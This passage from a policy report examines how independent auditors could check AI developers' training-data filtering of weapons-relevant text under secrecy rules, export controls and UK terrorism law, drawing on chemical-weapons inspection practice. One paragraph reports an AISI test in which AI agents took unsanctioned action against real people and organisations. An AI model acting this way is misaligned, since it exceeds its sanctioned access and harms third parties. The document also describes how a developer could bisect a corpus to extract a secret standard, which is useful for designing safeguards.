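In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, one of the organisations behind that letter compared AI with banking, arguing that banks' outside auditors have to understand how the rules define a violation. The same argument applies to the auditors that companies are now hiring under the White House accord, who may not have access to the government's definitions.

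Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats companies alike. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It points out that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them off the market, and that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner, who also wrote the list of open questions, wrote the article for a liberal think tank with little sympathy for Trump. But his worry would apply under any president. If two developers got different verdicts on similar models, outsiders couldn't tell whether the difference was fair.

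### Research centres as assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that no outside expert can catch its mistakes. This slightly overstates the agency's role, since the order has several departments develop the test together, but they are all part of the government, so the point about outside experts stands. A classified list for filtering would have the same defect. Developers could not notice if it omitted a subject, whereas any researcher can read WMDP and point out what is missing.

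The article proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. Universities or non-profits run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and a centre run by MITRE. The centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

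The centres would be independent of the developers but much less so of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so the department would choose, and in many cases fund, the people who check its own agency's standard. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists praises such centres for their alignment with government priorities and their objective analysis, but these conflict when a centre analyses its sponsor's work. A centre could probably catch technical mistakes in a classified standard, but it would find it harder to announce that the standard was bad.

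The centres named have their strengths in computing, so the government would need different ones for biology. It could start with the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are also centres of this kind. The department's laboratories also helped to build the nuclear classifier.

### What the auditor could report

Whoever applies the secret standard has to tell the developer something. Three forms of verdict are possible, and the more useful ones reveal more.

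| Verdict | What it reveals | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Very little, unless the developer can resubmit many times | Use the corpus or hold it back; after a fail, tighten the filter by guesswork |
| Broad category | The subject where the filter fell short, and possibly the documents if there are few of them | Remove or rescreen everything on that subject |
| Unclassified filter derived from secret criteria | The shareable indicators and every document they flag | Screen this corpus and later ones |

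A single "fail" on 375 million documents is almost no help in finding the secret. But a frustrated engineer might split the corpus in half, submit one half, and repeat with whichever half contained the problem. If one document caused the failure and the auditor's search were perfect, 29 verdicts would be enough to find it, because 2²⁹ is about 537 million, which is more than the number of documents. The auditor would have to limit resubmissions and report every failure in the same way, since an unusual refusal to explain one would be a clue.

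Under those limits the developer can do little. It could lower its classifier's threshold, but that would not help with a subject missing from its blocklist.

Naming a category is more helpful and need not be much more revealing. The regulation on nuclear secrets already lists publicly the areas that officials presume to be classified, such as detailed weapon designs and features of military reactors. How much naming a category reveals depends on how many documents it contains. If 40 documents held secrets and the auditor named a subject with 4,000 documents in the retained set, each would have a 1% chance of being one of the 40. The developer could delete all 4,000 and lose about one document in 94,000. If the subject had only 50 documents, naming it would come close to identifying the 40. An auditor should therefore set a minimum size before naming any category. A category can also be too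 large, because removing a whole field such as nuclear engineering would take useful knowledge out of the model.

An unclassified filter is the only one of the three that the developer can use without coming back to ask. It also reveals the most, since anyone who has it can run it over the public web and collect what it flags. That is acceptable only if most of the flagged documents contain no secrets. Low precision in identifying classified facts, normally a flaw in a filter, keeps those facts hidden here. Such a filter also fits the "no comment" policy, which allows cleared staff to collect documents on a general subject.

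The best arrangement is probably to give developers such a filter and have a research centre check the result against the secret criteria, reporting only a pass or a fail. After a failure, the agency that wrote the indicators could see which documents had slipped through and broaden the list, so the developer would not have to diagnose the problem. In the physicist's case, the agency would add an indicator that covered the old conference paper and a few thousand others like it, and the engineer would delete them all without learning which one had caused the change.

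## Which laws limit who may read, hold or share the material?

Auditors who never see a classified document must still comply with laws on unclassified information. Under US export controls, a developer may show some unpublished technical material only to certain people, and it is a federal crime to share weapons instructions for a violent purpose. In the UK, possessing or viewing certain text without a reasonable excuse can be an offence. None of these laws mentions people who check AI training data, so it is partly unclear how they apply to auditors.

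### Why public papers escape US export controls

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technical information, most of which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. The regulations do not apply to "published" information, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines as information available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. This includes information on open websites, in libraries and in journals that anyone may subscribe to.

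Most of a removed set is therefore outside these rules, because the test does not depend on how dangerous a text is. A foreign virologist in California may read a published paper on virus engineering as freely as an American may. The definition, in the government's online regulations (eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*), has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. The encryption exception could matter for a removed set with a lot of cybersecurity code. A developer may also have bought text that was never public, such as a company's laboratory manuals, which the exclusion would not cover.

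### When showing something counts as exporting it

A developer can export information without sending it abroad. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is usually called a "deemed export". According to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers, it can happen through a demonstration, a site visit or an oral briefing. Showing controlled material to a foreign auditor in the United States may therefore count as an export, even if the auditor takes no copies home.

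The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* adds an exemption for "protected individuals", who include refugees. It also lists universities and biochemical firms among the organisations that typically use deemed export licences.

The State Department's separate rules for military items apply a stricter test of nationality. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. If a reviewer was born an Iranian citizen and later became German, the Commerce Department would consider only Germany, while the State Department would also count Iran.

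### The developer's own labels and notes

The developer's specialists may have written notes on why particular documents are dangerous. Suppose one note corrects a method that fails as printed in a public paper. The exclusion for published information does not cover the correction, because nobody has published it.

The regulations probably don't cover a label on its own. They cover "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. From the word "hazardous" or a classifier score of 0.93, a reader could learn where to look but not how to make anything.

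The rules are less clear about a selection of papers when every paper is public but the list of chosen papers is not. Classification law has a rule for compilations, but the definition of "published" does not mention them. The regulations do not settle whether a collection of published papers also counts as published, though a developer could reasonably argue that it does.

A separate exclusion for fundamental research doesn't help much because it covers only results that researchers intend to publish. BIS states that results become subject to the regulations once a company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. A developer that responsibly keeps its experts' corrections secret therefore brings them under export control, although posting them on the web would generally remove them from it.

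University auditors can usually rely on the research exclusion for their own findings if they are free to publish them. They may let a sponsor check a draft for proprietary information that the sponsor gave them, but they lose the exclusion if they accept broader restrictions. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a developer releases to them for the research, so they may need a licence to read the developer's notes even if they plan to publish every result.

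Whether technology subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on how the government's control list classifies it, and on the country, the recipient and the intended use. A developer can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on licensing, although under the regulations, an opinion shouldn't be treated as a ruling that an item is subject to them. The developer therefore wouldn't get a general answer about expert notes, but a reply that these particular notes need no licence would be enough to start the audit.

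### What American criminal law requires

Section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code is much less of an obstacle. It covers teaching people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), this is a crime only if the offender either intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842*, which summarises a recent release of the code, gives the same requirement.

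The statute is broad about what counts as sharing. In a shorter version of its report, the Congressional Research Service notes that courts in other contexts have taken "distribution" to include email, and suggests that a court might also count advice on where to obtain ingredients or how to escape afterwards. But the statute does not punish reading or keeping a document, and an auditor who emails one to a second reviewer for grading has neither of the states of mind it requires.

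Carelessness is not enough for a conviction either. If an auditor left removed data on an open server and an attacker downloaded it, the auditor would not have intended an attack or known that one was planned. An auditor who strongly suspected a colleague of planning an attack and deliberately avoided finding out would be at more risk, because American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

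The definition of a weapon of mass destruction covers chemical and biological weapons but not malicious software, so section 842(p) is largely irrelevant to a reviewer of exploit code.

### The British offence of possessing or viewing

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) applies to information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism". A person commits an offence by collecting or recording such information, by possessing a document that contains it or, since 2019, by viewing such a document over the internet. The offence does not require a violent purpose, and the maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. Text about cyberattacks can qualify, because the act's definition of terrorism includes seriously disrupting an electronic system for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

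The courts have narrowed these words. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *R v G* that the information must by its nature give practical help to a terrorist, and that material people use for everyday purposes does not count. The ruling clearly protects someone who owns a street map, but it is less clear whether it protects someone who holds a scientific methods paper, which virologists may use every week and most people never would. A court would also find it hard to decide whether the vaccine handout that Ana and Ben graded differently is covered.

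A defendant who had a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty. The act gives three examples:

- The person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained or was likely to contain such information.
- The person was working as a journalist.
- The purpose was academic research.

The list of excuses is not exhaustive, so others can succeed. Once a defendant produces enough evidence of an excuse to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors in England and Wales also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who would have little reason to pursue an honest auditor. The risk of conviction therefore looks low, though an auditor's insurer may still dislike a defence that can be raised only after a charge.

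### Keeping a sample of the removed set

The first excuse suits an auditor who reads the retained set. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, someone who reads 30,000 will find about three, and has no particular reason to expect one in any given file. The excuse is weak for an auditor who reads the removed set. If one in nine of those documents is proxy text, as estimated earlier, a sample of 500 would contain about 55. Even if real weapons-relevant text is rarer, an auditor who asks for documents because a filter flagged them can hardly claim to have had no reason to expect it.

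Academic research is a better excuse for a university virologist studying how well filters work than for an accounting firm doing a paid audit. Whether it covers the audit at all is unsettled, even if the firm hires the same virologist to do the same reading. The firm would probably have to rely on the general defence and show that it needed the documents to check a safety measure. That excuse seems strong during the audit. It weakens if a copy is still on someone's laptop two years later, because it has to cover keeping the documents as well as reading them.

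Since 2019, avoiding copies has offered limited legal protection, because the offence also covers viewing material over the internet. A developer can sensibly block downloads from its server, but a British auditor who logs in from home to read the documents is still viewing them online. Reading them in the developer's office on a machine with no internet connection might avoid the offence altogether, if the auditor never has enough control over the files to "possess" them. Notes that repeat the useful details would count as making a record.

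### The precedent of testing for abuse images

The law is stricter for child sexual abuse images. Creating, possessing or distributing them is illegal in the UK even if a computer generated them, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Software can find known images by matching digital fingerprints, but to test whether an AI model will produce new ones, a tester has to ask it for one, and if the model complies, the test creates an illegal image.

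The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not check that their safeguards worked. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) announced on 12 November 2025 that the government wanted to change this. Two weeks later, a minister told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

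The proposal is now section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them. It is unclear whether the government has made any such regulations yet. A tester has no new protection until the government makes them and authorises that tester.

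Even a fully working scheme would be of limited use to someone auditing a corpus. It covers activities "in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, which may or may not include reading a model's training data. Its list of offences extends to text, since it includes possessing a written manual on abuse, but it contains no terrorism offences. The Secretary of State can amend the list by regulations, but the Home Office justified that power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images, so using it to add section 58 would be hard to justify.

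### Would authorised readers of weapons text help?

A similar authorisation for weapons-relevant text would solve a real but small problem in the UK. Testers of abuse images needed permission because the law treated testing as a crime, whereas an auditor of weapons text already has a plausible defence and mainly lacks certainty. Authorisation would give auditors that certainty before they began work, which would matter most to commercial firms that cannot rely on the academic example. It could also come with rules on storage and deletion, and penalties for carelessness.

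The drawback of licensing some readers is that everyone else's legal position would look weaker. If a university virologist now relies on academic research as her justification for holding the material, the university's lawyers might want her to get official authorisation too. The Home Secretary would also gain influence over who audits AI companies, much like an agency that grants security clearances.

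Parliament would probably do more good with a smaller change, adding good-faith audits of AI training data to the examples of a reasonable excuse, alongside journalism and academic research. Prosecutors could offer some of the same reassurance sooner by publishing guidance. There is little need for either change in the United States, because section 842(p) does not punish reading or possession. An American developer with foreign auditors would benefit more from clear advice from BIS on expert notes.

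### A British auditor, a German colleague and an American developer

Suppose Helen, a British virologist, and Lukas, a German chemist who lives in London, work for a commercial audit firm there. An American developer hires the firm to examine its removed set. Helen and Lukas spend a week at the developer's office in California, continue remotely from London, and want to keep 500 documents as evidence for their findings. The developer's specialists have added notes to some of the documents.

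**US export controls.** In either country, Helen and Lukas can both read the documents from the public web. The notes are riskier because, if they contain controlled technology, showing them to Helen in California is an export to the UK. Showing them to Lukas there is an export to Germany, unless he has since become a permanent resident of the UK, in which case it is also an export to the UK. Sending the notes to London would be an ordinary export, and Lukas reading them there could count as a further export to Germany, although BIS exempts some releases of that kind. It is unsettled whether short labels count as technology and whether the choice of public papers counts as published. The UK also has export controls, which could apply if Lukas later emailed the notes to Berlin.

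The developer can avoid most of this by removing the notes before the audit. That would also keep Helen and Lukas's grading independent of the developer's.

The developer distributes weapons-relevant text to Helen, and Helen discusses it with Lukas. Neither the developer nor Helen commits an offence under section 842(p), because neither intends a violent crime or knows of anyone who does. This is the most settled part of the case. The conclusion would change if Lukas told Helen that he planned to use a document in an attack and she then sent it to him.

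**Section 58** of the Terrorism Act still applies to Helen and Lukas abroad, because another section extends the offence to what UK nationals and residents do overseas. During their week in California, they might avoid the offence by reading on an offline machine that the developer controls, though whether that amounts to possession is unsettled. Once they log in from London, they are viewing the documents over the internet and need a reasonable excuse for any that meet the test. They can't plead ignorance, because they know what a removed set is for, and a commercial audit may not count as academic research.

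Their best defence is that they are reading the documents for an audit. The firm should have a written instruction from the developer explaining why the pair need to read them, and a separate reason for keeping the 500, with a date for deleting them. If Helen later wants to use the sample in a university study, she will need a new reason to hold it and the developer's permission, though academic research is one of the excuses listed in the act.

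## What may auditors copy, keep and publish?

Helen and Lukas want to keep 500 documents so that another expert can check their grades later. Auditors of American public companies must similarly keep their working papers for seven years, in enough detail for an experienced auditor who wasn't involved to follow what they did. But Helen and Lukas's folder would be riskier to keep than a company's invoices, because it would hold some of the most dangerous documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions, already sorted.

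The developer can keep the documents locked on its own premises, because auditors need to take away only numbers and digital fingerprints that would expose any later tampering with the documents. Most of the facts that would reveal a careless audit are safe to publish. The experts' reasons for grading particular documents are often unsafe to publish, so a few outsiders have to check them in private.

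Chemical weapons inspections are the best precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter military sites and factories that hold trade secrets. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, governs what they may do with what they learn. It binds states as firmly as the main articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A longer policy, OPCW (2017), sets out the daily procedures.

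### Getting access

The *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site let inspectors choose what to inspect but leave much of the handling to the host's staff. If the inspectors want a photograph, the host takes it and each side keeps a copy. If they want to see a machine run, they ask the staff to run it. In an equivalent audit, Helen would use her own random numbers to pick the documents, and the developer's engineer would put them on a screen.

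Hosts may also hide things from inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects of cheating, and the two sides then negotiate "managed access". According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to enter. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover.

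No state appears to have ever demanded a challenge inspection, so this bargain is untested outside exercises. The OPCW does carry out routine inspections around the world each year to check what states have declared, and most declared industrial sites are eligible, according to UK government guidance for the companies involved.

A developer would have reasons to withhold parts of a corpus, such as customers' data or text it has licensed. Withholding even a few documents can undermine a statistical claim. Suppose an auditor samples 30,000 retained documents to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, and the developer withholds 200 of them as confidential. If all 200 were hazardous, the rate in the sample would be at least 1 in 150. The developer would have to offer partial access, similar to the half-lifted cover, perhaps by blacking out customers' names and leaving the technical text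 visible.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a worse guide to handling the hazardous text. It lets hosts hide information unrelated to chemical weapons, but in an audit of filtering, the dangerous passages are the evidence. It also allows the OPCW to release any information if the state concerned consents, which makes sense when that state would suffer the harm. If text removed from the training data leaked, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer, so the developer's consent should not be enough to allow its release.

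The reading room needs secure computers too, especially if the auditors use AI agents to search the documents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its testing.

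These changes followed an incident with AI agents, not a leak of documents. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, also covers containing agents. It recommends limited permissions, passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsed shutdowns. Neither is specifically about protecting hazardous text, but some of the advice still applies. The institute's security team first noticed the incident through unusual data transfers leaving its systems, and the same kind of monitoring could catch an auditor, or an auditor's agent, sending documents out.

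### Taking notes

OPCW inspectors may not record sensitive information they come across by accident if it is irrelevant to the treaty. If some of it ends up in their notes or on their equipment, they must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision. The policy also mentions changing clothes, because dust on them can reveal what a factory makes.

Helen and Lukas have more trouble with relevant information. Ben, in the earlier example, graded a vaccine handout as hazardous because its fixes would also work on a related virus that infects people. A written record of that reason is more dangerous than the handout, because an attacker could learn from it what the handout is good for. The OPCW likewise warns that analysis can produce information more sensitive than its sources.

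The notes that leave the building should therefore be in shorthand, such as "Document 417, hazardous, criterion 2, certain". As long as the criteria are in writing, a second expert can see from this which rule Helen applied, while a thief would learn nothing useful. If a grade needs a fuller explanation, Helen can type it on the developer's machine and leave it there with the document.

The OPCW also records which of its staff open each confidential item, and when. For the most sensitive material, a senior colleague normally has to approve any copying, and staff must number each copy. If a document from an audit appeared online, a similar log would at least narrow down whom to question.

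### Substitutes for a copy

The simplest substitute is a random number that the developer assigns to each sampled document. The developer keeps the list that links numbers to files. Without that list, someone who stole a number could not use it to find the document, as they could with a web address. But auditors cannot tell from the number whether the developer has since replaced the file with a milder one.

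Auditors can keep a digital fingerprint of each document they read. A standard program turns a document of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to an unknown document, or to construct a second document with the same string. Auditors can therefore use the fingerprints to detect whether a document has been replaced.

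Ordinary fingerprints are risky here because most of the documents are public. An attacker who stole 500 fingerprints could download a large copy of the web, fingerprint every page and look for matches. At 750 words each, 400 million documents come to about two terabytes. A computer that fingerprints half a gigabyte a second would get through them in just over an hour.

Attaching a different long random number to each document before fingerprinting it keeps the fingerprints from matching anything on the web. The developer stores these numbers with the documents, and the auditors take away only the fingerprints. If someone later questions the grade of document 417, the developer produces the document and its random number, and the auditors check that the two together give the fingerprint they kept. The auditors have to compute the fingerprints themselves on the day they read the documents,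 or they can't be sure what the developer stored.

Counts reveal less than either. A count such as "twelve missed documents in biology" gives an attacker nothing to search for, but a count for one particular virus might give them something. Auditors can limit counts to categories above a minimum size, the same minimum that would stop a verdict from pointing to a secret.

None of these lets anyone repeat the grading, so someone still has to keep the documents. The treaty allows inspectors' photographs, plans and other papers to stay under lock and key at the site if they are needed only there. A developer could likewise encrypt the sampled documents, the random numbers and the auditors' written reasons, and give the auditors the only key. Neither side could then open the sealed sample alone. (For British auditors, leaving the text behind also reduces the risk of a possession charge.)

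In an audit of the retained set, the sealed sample should include all 30,000 documents the auditors read, not just the few they flagged. A careless reviewer's worst mistakes are hazardous documents passed as harmless, and a sample of only flagged documents would leave these out.

The developer might lose the sample, by accident or otherwise, and fingerprints protect against tampering but not loss. The audit contract could address this by counting every sealed document the developer fails to produce as a hazardous one that the filter missed. The OPCW's inspectors face less of this risk because physical samples can be split. The host may keep a portion, and at least two laboratories analyse any sample that goes off-site.

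Before the inspectors leave a site, they give the host a signed list of everything they are taking, and the host countersigns it. Helen and Lukas would list only 500 numbers, 500 fingerprints and a page or two of grades.

### What the report can say

The treaty offers little guidance on publication because its routine inspection reports are confidential. They go to the OPCW and governments, whereas an audit of an AI developer is also meant to reassure the public.

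The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. Its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests of models into three tiers.

| Tier | Readers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, methods in outline, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis |
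| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and some agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private datasets |

Training data is in the most private tier, although according to a footnote, developers may wish to disclose that they have excluded certain data, such as virology. A developer could follow this guidance by announcing that it had filtered its training data, without sharing any of the evidence.

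The forum also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because there is then less to hide and outsiders need the details to check the claim. When developers say that they have filtered their training data, it is usually to support this kind of claim. But only the second reason applies to the data itself. If a test shows that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, the model's answers are fairly safe to publish, whereas the data that a filter removes is equally hazardous whether or not the filter worked.

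Developers may disclose less under the tiers when the results are bad. That is sensible while a weakness remains unfixed, but outsiders would see the most detail about audits that went well. The forum suggests sharing news of a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. An audit report could follow the same rule, with the date for wider sharing printed in the first version.

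In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) are more specific about what readers need. After consulting 23 experts, they drew up a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. The standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test. Much of its checklist would suit an audit of filtering: how many items there were, who graded them, how often the graders agreed, what result would have counted against the conclusion, and whether anyone notable disagreed with it. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, they recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and printing that party's statement in the report.

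SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped build WMDP, already tests models before release and has published its own rules. It keeps control of the analysis and the writing. Developers see its report in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material, using BioTIER's categories or advice from academics, civil society and governments. When it redacts something, it states whether the redaction affects the conclusions. If it had too little access to judge the model properly, it says so publicly.

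SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions from everyone outside the organisation and gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions. An auditor could use the same trick on a filter. Having found 12 missed documents, the auditor would name six and hold back the rest while the developer improved the filter. If the new version caught the first six and none of the others, the developer would probably have deleted six documents without mending anything. (The auditor would have to name the other six before training began.)

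### Can redaction hide a weak audit?

It certainly can. A report with black bars over its examples gives no sign of whether its reviewers were careful virologists or bored accountants.

Much of the information that would expose a bad audit, such as the sample size, is not hazardous, so auditors have no security reason to redact it. Suppose a report states that the auditors picked 30,000 retained documents at random and the developer withheld none of them. It also states that the reviewers found two hazardous documents and caught 45 of 50 planted papers. Readers can then calculate an upper limit on the rate of hazardous documents themselves. With two finds instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6.3, so the true rate is probably below 6.3 in 30,000, or about 1 in 4,800. Allowing for the 10% of planted papers that the reviewers missed raises that limit to about 1 in 4,300.

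Auditors should also have to report how the developer behaved. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. Inspectors who disagree with each other after a routine inspection may attach their own observations to the report.

These figures can't show whether the auditor should have found 20 hazardous documents instead of two. The usual proposal is to give a fuller version of the report to a small set of trusted readers. This only works if they also open the sealed sample, because a careless auditor's fuller report will contain the same mistakes.

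Rereading a tenth of the sample would be a useful check on the first reviewers. If they had passed 18 hazardous documents as harmless, a competent second reader who reread 3,000 of the 30,000 documents at random would have an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of finding at least one of them. At a minute each, this would take 50 hours. The second reader would not need a copy, because the documents could be shown only on a screen or released only for the length of a meeting, two options in the OPCW's rules for releasing information.

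Deciding who picks the trusted readers is harder. A developer has a reason to pick lenient ones, and the forum's "trusted networks" include key vendors, some of whom presumably depend on developers for business. Auditors would be tempted to pick friends. A government could exclude its critics or give foreigners access last, as the White House briefly did with the UK's evaluators.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sends every state a list of proposed inspectors in advance, and a state may refuse anyone on it. But once a state receives notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone from the inspection team. A standing list of trusted readers could work the same way. Developers could object early to a competitor's former employee, but could not veto a reader assigned after a bad result.

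Choosing the readers by lot would help further. If five of the 20 people on the list were too friendly to the developer, two readers drawn at random would both be among those five only about 5% of the time.

AI auditing has no equivalent of the OPCW to keep such a list, and the field is so small that filling one would be difficult. Two of STREAM's authors, for instance, work for SecureBio. The hardest part may be finding 20 qualified people who have not worked with one another. Even so, a flawed list would be better than letting the audited company choose.

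### Destroying the evidence, or losing it

Seven years is far too long to keep hazardous text on an auditor's laptop, but it is reasonable for a sealed sample on the premises of the developer, which probably has the same text anyway. The sample may be needed that long because people use open-weight models for years and may question a model's filtering long after its release.

The OPCW's policy calls for witnesses and written records when its staff destroy confidential material. Outside laboratories must destroy or return their samples, and the inspected state learns which they did. Witnesses are less useful for digital files, because someone who watches an engineer delete one copy of a document can't see whether there is another on a backup drive. Preventing copying therefore matters more.

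The OPCW's director-general must promptly investigate a breach of confidentiality if there is sufficient evidence of one or a member state alleges one. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and their record on confidentiality counts in their performance reviews.

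A private audit would need substitutes for most of this. Its contract could name an independent investigator whom either side could call in. The treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for its staff's breaches. An international body may need that protection, but it is not worth copying for a private firm, which would then have less reason to be careful.

Punishing a leak does not recover the information, and a public announcement could make the leak worse by telling people what to look for. The parties would do better to tell the government first and announce only that a breach occurred, without describing the documents until officials have judged the danger.

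### Rules for each item

The table below combines existing practice with suggestions, and no organisation has adopted these rules as a set. A dagger (†) marks an entry, or part of one, that follows existing practice in chemical inspections, financial auditing, AI evaluation or published research on filtering.

| Item | Who may view it | May auditors copy it? | How long to keep it | What auditors may publish |
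|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained set | The whole audit team, which picks its own sample† | No; the sample stays with the developer† | Sealed sample: seven years† | Sample size; missed documents by broad subject |
| Removed set | Named specialists, with a log of everything they open† | No; the sample stays with the developer† | Sealed sample: seven years†, then deletion before a witness† | Share of the corpus removed†; share of the sample that was harmless |
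| Blocklist | Specialists in each subject, on the developer's machines | No; fingerprint only | The version used: as long as the model is available | Number of terms†; broad subjects covered |
| Labelled examples | Specialists who have first graded the same documents without the labels | No; fingerprints only | Sealed sample: until the second reader has finished | Number of examples†; who labelled them; how often they agreed |
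| Classifier | Auditors see scores for documents they submit, but never receive the file | No; fingerprint only | The version used: as long as the model is available | Threshold, recall and precision, with the size of the test† |

The labelled examples are kept for the shortest time because they are the most concentrated hazardous material on the list. Deleting the sealed sample early would prevent anyone from reopening a dispute about what the developer meant by "hazardous", but the written criteria would survive, and they are a better record of that meaning.

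Whether to publish blocklists is harder to decide, because the terms would help both critics and attackers. Publishing the broad subjects would at least let outsiders notice when a whole field is missing.

Auditors who can submit documents to a classifier could misuse it to find dangerous pages on the web, so the developer should limit how many documents they submit. An audit might need scores for 50,000 documents. If the developer set the limit there, someone who stole the auditors' password could search only 50,000 pages for the most dangerous ones, rather than 400 million.

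## Can the filtering be checked without people reading the hazardous text?

A developer could spare auditors most of their reading by letting a computer examine the documents and report only the results. Child-safety researchers have searched a set of billions of images this way without looking at the illegal ones, and DNA manufacturers can screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences that they never see. Both methods require someone to have identified what to look for, and recognising a hazardous document that nobody has listed takes judgement. AI models are not yet reliable enough at this to replace experts, but they could greatly reduce how much experts have to read.

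### Matching against a protected list

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.8 billion links to images, with captions, that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, showed that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). US law barred Thiel from looking for such images himself. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed none of the images.

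Thiel described the method in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). He submitted the links that LAION's software had rated most likely to be explicit to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched each image, reduced it to a digital fingerprint and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. These fingerprints are "perceptual", so an image usually still matches after small changes such as resizing, which would prevent a match between exact fingerprints.

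Thiel passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could look at the images and reject false alarms. He then searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. A classifier from the child-safety group Thorn scanned for abuse images that were not on any list, and the centre checked its top results too.

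404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and that outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and cleaned it. LAION (2024) reports that the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million fingerprints, and Thiel another 3,114. LAION removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. The two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of those links, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, matched only Thiel's fingerprints. The figure of 2,236, which LAION calls an upper limit, can only be a limit on images that somebody had already found.

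As Thiel had warned, comparing the old and new versions could have revealed exactly which links LAION had removed. The cleaned research version therefore leaves out about 65 million links, most of them to legal images. About one in 29,000 of those links is a suspected match.

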